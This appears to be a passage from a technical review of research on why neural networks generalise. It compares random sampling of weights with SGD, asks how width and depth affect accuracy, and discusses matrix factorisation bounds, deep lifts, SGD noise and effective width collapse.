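In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) called the procedure "Guess and Check". They also trained networks with several optimisers that do not use gradients. With very few training samples, these optimisers reached about the same test accuracy as SGD, and the researchers concluded that generalisation doesn't depend strongly on the optimiser. Their explanation, the volume hypothesis, is that fits that generalise well take up far more of the weight space than fits that generalise badly, so a random search will usually find a good one.

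### How the initial weights affected the comparison

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced the similar results to the initial weights that Chiang and colleagues used for SGD. They trained LeNet, a small image classifier with two convolutional and three fully connected layers, on 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. For each method and choice of initial weights, they collected 2,000 networks that classified all 16 images correctly.

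| How the networks came to fit the 16 images | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | 82.8% |
| SGD, initial weights uniform between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard initial weights | 96.3% |

Chiang and colleagues drew their initial weights uniformly between −1 and 1, which is unusually large for this network. Large weights produce large outputs, which nearly stop SGD once it classifies every training image correctly. With the usual classification loss, the gradient from one image is proportional to 1/(1 + e^z), where z is the output for the correct class minus the output for the other class. This factor is 0.27 when z = 1 but about two billionths when z = 20. Training therefore stalled while some images were still close to the boundary between the classes.

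The standard method scales the initial weights to the size of each layer, which keeps the outputs moderate and lets SGD keep improving the fit. Rescaling doesn't affect sampling, because multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by a positive number multiplies all the outputs by the same amount, so the predicted class doesn't change.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from 500 sampled networks that already fitted all the training images, and their average test accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%. The fits that SGD reaches must therefore take up only a small part of the volume of perfect fits, contrary to the volume hypothesis. Neyshabur and colleagues' assertion also fails here, because a typical fit was right on 83% of test images, compared with 50% expected from guessing. On this task, the architecture accounts for most of the accuracy above chance, and SGD adds another 13.5 percentage points if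 it starts from suitable weights.

### Adding width and adding depth

To study width, Peleg and Hein shrank all the layers of LeNet together. Their MNIST networks ranged from 269 to 43,746 parameters, and even the smallest could fit any labels on the training sets they used, which had at most 32 images. For each training set size and method, they produced 100 networks that fit the training set, then repeated this with four different sets of images. To study depth, they started with a network a third of the full width and repeatedly removed its largest layer.

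| Change to the network | Accuracy of sampled networks | Accuracy after SGD | Chance that random weights fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| More width | almost unchanged | rises | almost unchanged |
| More depth | falls | falls or stays the same | falls |

The gain from width therefore came from SGD, while the loss from depth came mainly from the architecture. The one exception for width was CIFAR-10, where sampled LeNets improved slightly up to a third of the full width. SGD could compensate for depth on easy tasks such as telling 0 from 7, but on harder ones such as telling 3 from 5, networks trained by SGD lost accuracy much as sampled networks did. Peleg and Hein stressed that these results do not mean depth is harmful in general, because deep networks do very well with enough data.

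Wider networks trained by SGD also had a larger margin, the distance between the training images and the boundary where the predicted class changes. In sampled networks, the margin increased very little with width. The larger margin could plausibly explain the higher accuracy, but the experiment shows only that the two increased together.

Chiang and colleagues reported that sampled networks also improve with width. They compared networks of different widths at the same normalised loss, calculated after dividing each network's output by the product of its layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights). This norm can be much larger than the factor by which a wide layer amplifies its input. A random 100 × 100 matrix with entries of variance 1 has a Frobenius norm of about 100 but stretches vectors by a factor of at most about 20. For a 10 × 10 matrix, the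 figures are about 10 and 6. Equal normalised losses are therefore not comparable across widths. When Peleg and Hein divided by an estimate of the network's steepest slope instead, wider sampled networks did worse than narrower ones at the same normalised loss. They based their own conclusion on average test accuracy, which needs no normalisation.

When Peleg and Hein trained the narrowest networks on 400 images, the networks still fitted every image and generalised well, so good weights existed at that width. SGD didn't find them when it had only a few images. Peleg and Hein asked whether a different optimiser could. If so, large networks might be needed only to make up for a weakness of SGD.

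They found the same effect of width in a small residual network and in a multilayer perceptron, which has only fully connected layers. The perceptron had layers of 120, 60, 30, 12 and 2 units and was trained on shrunken images. It is the closest of the three to a two-layer network, but none of the width experiments used a single hidden layer. All the tasks had two classes, and the samples were tiny compared with ordinary training sets, although one check with 128 images gave the same trend. The results are good evidence that the benefit of width can come from SGD, but they don't establish how much of it does when there are thousands of examples.

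### Sampling wide matrix factorisations

Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that sampling gets worse with width in matrix factorisation, where a network has to reconstruct a matrix from partial information about it. The simplest version multiplies two weight matrices, which makes it a two-layer linear network with several outputs. Its width K is the number of columns in the first matrix and rows in the second. As K grows, the test error of sampled factorisations rises until it is no better than that of random weights chosen without using the training data. They describe this as the first case in which sampling is provably worse than gradient descent.

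A small example shows why. Suppose every entry of a 2 × 2 matrix is 1, and the training data reveal all but the bottom-right entry. The model for the entry in row i and column j is

Yᵢⱼ = (1/√K) Σₖ aᵢₖ bₖⱼ,

where all the a and b weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. If K = 1, the missing entry is a₂b₂ = (a₂b₁)(a₁b₂)/(a₁b₁), which equals 1 for any weights that fit the other three entries. Every fit is then correct.

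If K is very large, each entry is a sum of many small random terms, so the four entries behave like independent Gaussian numbers. Knowing three of them doesn't help predict the fourth. The sampled value has mean 0 and variance 1, which gives an expected squared error of 2, the same as with no training data.

Gradient descent from small initial weights avoids this problem. It first builds up the strongest pattern in the data, so the product stays close to a matrix of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. The only such matrix that fits the three known entries has a 1 in the missing place. Extra width allows many other fits, but gradient descent doesn't reach them.

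Alexander and colleagues also proved that sampling improves with depth, the opposite of what Peleg and Hein found for images. A likely reason is that a few directions dominate a product of many random matrices, so a deep factorisation is biased towards low-rank matrices even before training. This bias helps when the true matrix has low rank, but it may not help with photographs or digits.

The same averaging can explain why sampled image classifiers neither improved nor fell to chance as they widened. The outputs of a very wide random network are also approximately Gaussian, but similar inputs tend to have similar outputs, so fitting one image still provides information about others like it. The correlations between outputs approach fixed values as the width grows, so both the accuracy of sampled networks and the chance that random weights fit the training data should level off, as they did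 in Peleg and Hein's experiments. Sampling very wide networks is in effect a kernel method, and on the XOR mixture it should need about as many training examples as random features do.

### Deep lifts

Madhow and Wang reached a more favourable conclusion about sampling. Their bound guarantees a small error for a randomly drawn network that fits the training data, if a much smaller network can produce the labels and there are enough training examples. They chose random drawing because it doesn't select for simplicity, so any success must come from the architecture. The method is theoretical, since nobody could draw such a network in practice.

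The proof compares the volume of good fits with the volume of bad ones. If a particular setting of the weights is wrong on at least a fraction t of new inputs, the probability that it fits n independent training examples is at most (1 − t)ⁿ, which is about 10^(−46) for t = 0.1 and n = 1,000. Averaged over training sets, bad fits therefore occupy at most this share of the weight space.

Good fits must occupy more than that. Madhow and Wang construct them by placing a copy of the small network inside the large one and switching off the surplus units with strongly negative biases. They call this construction a deep lift. The copied weights can vary a little without changing the output much, and any weight that multiplies the output of a switched-off unit can take any value at all. Suppose C weights must stay in narrow ranges, each covering a fraction 1/q of the values allowed. The good fits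 then occupy at least q^(−C) of the space, and they outweigh the bad ones once

t > C log q / n,

apart from a small extra term. The probability of a wrong prediction is therefore unlikely to exceed about C log q / n.

In a deep network, most of the weights are free. If two neighbouring layers have 1,000 units each and the small network needs ten per layer, 990,000 of the million weights between them can take any value. In a two-layer network, a much smaller share is free, because a surplus unit stays off only if its D input weights are small and its bias is strongly negative. Only its single output weight can take any value. Each surplus unit therefore adds about D + 1 constrained weights, and the bound gets worse as the network widens.

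The idea comes from Buzaglo and colleagues in 2024, who restricted each weight to a finite set of values. Madhow and Wang extended it to continuous weights and to training sets with some wrong labels.

Their theorem doesn't contradict the one about matrix factorisation, because the two results let different quantities grow:

| Result | Held fixed | Grows | Effect on sampled networks |
|---|---|---|---|
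| Peleg and Hein, image classifiers | training set | width | accuracy almost unchanged |
| Alexander and colleagues, matrix factorisation | training set | width | error rises to chance |
| Madhow and Wang, ReLU networks | width and depth | training set | error tends to zero with correct labels |

If the training set is fixed and width grows, Madhow and Wang's bound eventually exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The test error itself probably rises too, because a prediction counts as correct only if it falls within a fixed tolerance. The output of a two-layer network with K random units varies by an amount proportional to √K, and fitting n examples removes only part of this variation at other inputs. The chance that a new prediction falls within the tolerance should therefore shrink as 1/√K. Peleg and Hein's classifiers avoided this problem because only the order of their outputs mattered, not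 their size.

So a network whose weights are chosen crudely can generalise, given enough data for its size. But none of these results shows that sampled networks gain from extra width as SGD-trained networks do. Madhow and Wang themselves cite Peleg and Hein, and Alexander and colleagues, as evidence that architecture alone is not a full explanation.

### How much the randomness of SGD matters

Even if the benefit comes from SGD, it may not come from SGD's randomness. Peleg and Hein used two images per step in their main experiments, so they did not separate the effect of random batches from the effect of following a gradient. Neyshabur and colleagues got almost the same results with a non-random method. Peleg and Hein also cite Geiping and colleagues (2022), who found that gradient descent without random batches, but with explicit regularisation, performed about as well as SGD.

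Ben Arous and colleagues calculated when the randomness in online SGD changes the path of training. If the learning rate is small enough, the order parameters follow gradient descent on the expected loss as the dimension D grows. At a critical learning rate, which is proportional to 1/D for their two-layer networks, a correction to this path appears. The first-layer step in our notation already contains the factor of 1/D, so the critical case is a constant η.

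The critical size follows from counting how fast the noise adds up. On the XOR mixture, one SGD step with learning rate c/D adds a multiple of the input x to a unit's weight vector. The input has a squared length of about σ²D, almost all of it in directions that carry no information about the label. The step therefore adds a squared length proportional to

(c/D)² × σ²D = c²σ²/D.

Training takes about D/c steps to make noticeable progress, and over those steps the additions total about cσ², whatever the dimension. With a learning rate much smaller than 1/D, the total would vanish. In the useful directions μ and ν, the random changes mostly cancel, and their total variance is only about c/D.

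The main effect of the randomness in SGD is therefore predictable, and it is to lengthen the weight vectors in useless directions. The η² term in the teacher-student equations has the same effect, and it accounts for all of the difference in final error between networks with one layer trained and networks with both trained.

Ben Arous and colleagues worked out the consequences exactly for a simpler problem, in which SGD has to find a hidden unit vector u. Each sample is the D × D matrix s uuᵀ plus fresh Gaussian noise, where s is the strength of the signal. With learning rate c/D, their equations give a final overlap between the estimate and u of

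√(s − c) if s > c, and zero otherwise.

Gradient descent on the expected loss reaches an overlap of √s for any positive s. With c = 1, SGD ends with an overlap of 0.45 instead of 1.10 at s = 1.2, and with an overlap of zero at s = 0.8. The randomness only does harm here, and a smaller learning rate reduces that harm but requires more samples.

Randomness can also help. At the critical learning rate, the expected loss fluctuates near some poor resting points, which lets SGD escape, whereas with much smaller steps it stays stuck. Ben Arous and colleagues compared this with the observation that deep networks often train best at the largest stable learning rate, but left a detailed study for later.

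The higher success rate of wide networks on the XOR mixture depends on the random initial weights, not on random samples. The correction is proportional to σ², so it disappears in the low-noise limit that gives the success probability. Exact gradient descent on the expected loss would get stuck from the same initial weights.

### Effective width collapse

Training can also leave a wide network computing a function that a much narrower one could compute. In *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) proved a result of this kind for infinitely wide two-layer ReLU networks, in the mean-field limit, trained repeatedly on a fixed set of n examples. They used Mei and colleagues' noisy SGD, which includes weight decay and adds random noise to the weights.

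Liang and colleagues studied where training settles in the long run, then let the added noise shrink to zero. Under some technical assumptions about this limit, the units' input weights and biases point in at most 2P − 1 directions, where P is the number of ways a flat boundary can divide the training inputs into two groups. Units that point in the same direction can be replaced by one, so the network's effective width is at most 2P − 1 however many units it has. Liang and colleagues also proved that no two units with different directions are active on exactly the same set of training examples.

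The collapse comes from weight decay together with the shape of the ReLU. Combine a unit's input weights and bias into one vector z, and consider all the units that are active on the same training examples. For these units the ReLU is linear on the training set. If each has the best output weight for its z, its contribution to the loss is

(γ/2) [|z|² − (p·z)²],

where γ is the strength of weight decay and p is a vector that depends on the network's remaining errors on those examples. If p is shorter than 1, the contribution is smallest at z = 0, so the units shrink to nothing. If p has length 1, the contribution is zero along p and positive in every other direction, so only units that point along p can survive. If p is longer than 1, units along p can keep growing, which changes the errors and therefore p itself. This leaves at most one direction for each set of active examples. There are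 2P such sets, including the empty one, which contributes no direction. The full proof also has to handle directions on the border between two sets.

For nine training points in a plane, P is at most 37, so 1,000 hidden units collapse to at most 73 directions. In higher dimensions, the limit on directions is much too large to be useful. With 100 points in ten dimensions, it can be about 35 trillion, far more than the width of any real network.

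A small effective width doesn't guarantee a small test error either. Liang and colleagues note that their limit grows with the number of training examples, and that functions with a limited number of flat pieces can still be very complicated. They suggest basing a guarantee on a bound on the slope of the learned function instead. That bound doesn't depend on width and tightens with stronger weight decay.

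The proof needs the added noise because Mei and colleagues' guarantee of a single resting point depends on it. Without the noise, nobody has proved that this kind of training converges to a solution that theorists can describe well enough for the proof. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on how SGD picks its examples, so the theorem is not evidence that random batches cause the collapse. Earlier work found a similar limit of 2P units for networks that fit the data with the smallest possible weights, without considering how to train them.

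The collapse also occurred in experiments without added noise. Liang and colleagues trained a network with 1,000 hidden units on nine points in a plane, using ordinary SGD with weight decay for two million steps. The input weights and biases formed a few groups, with angles of at most 0.045 degrees within each group. However, the initial weights were only about 0.001, and other researchers have found that very small initial weights can make units align early in training. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the alignment came from the mechanism in the theorem or from the small initial weights.
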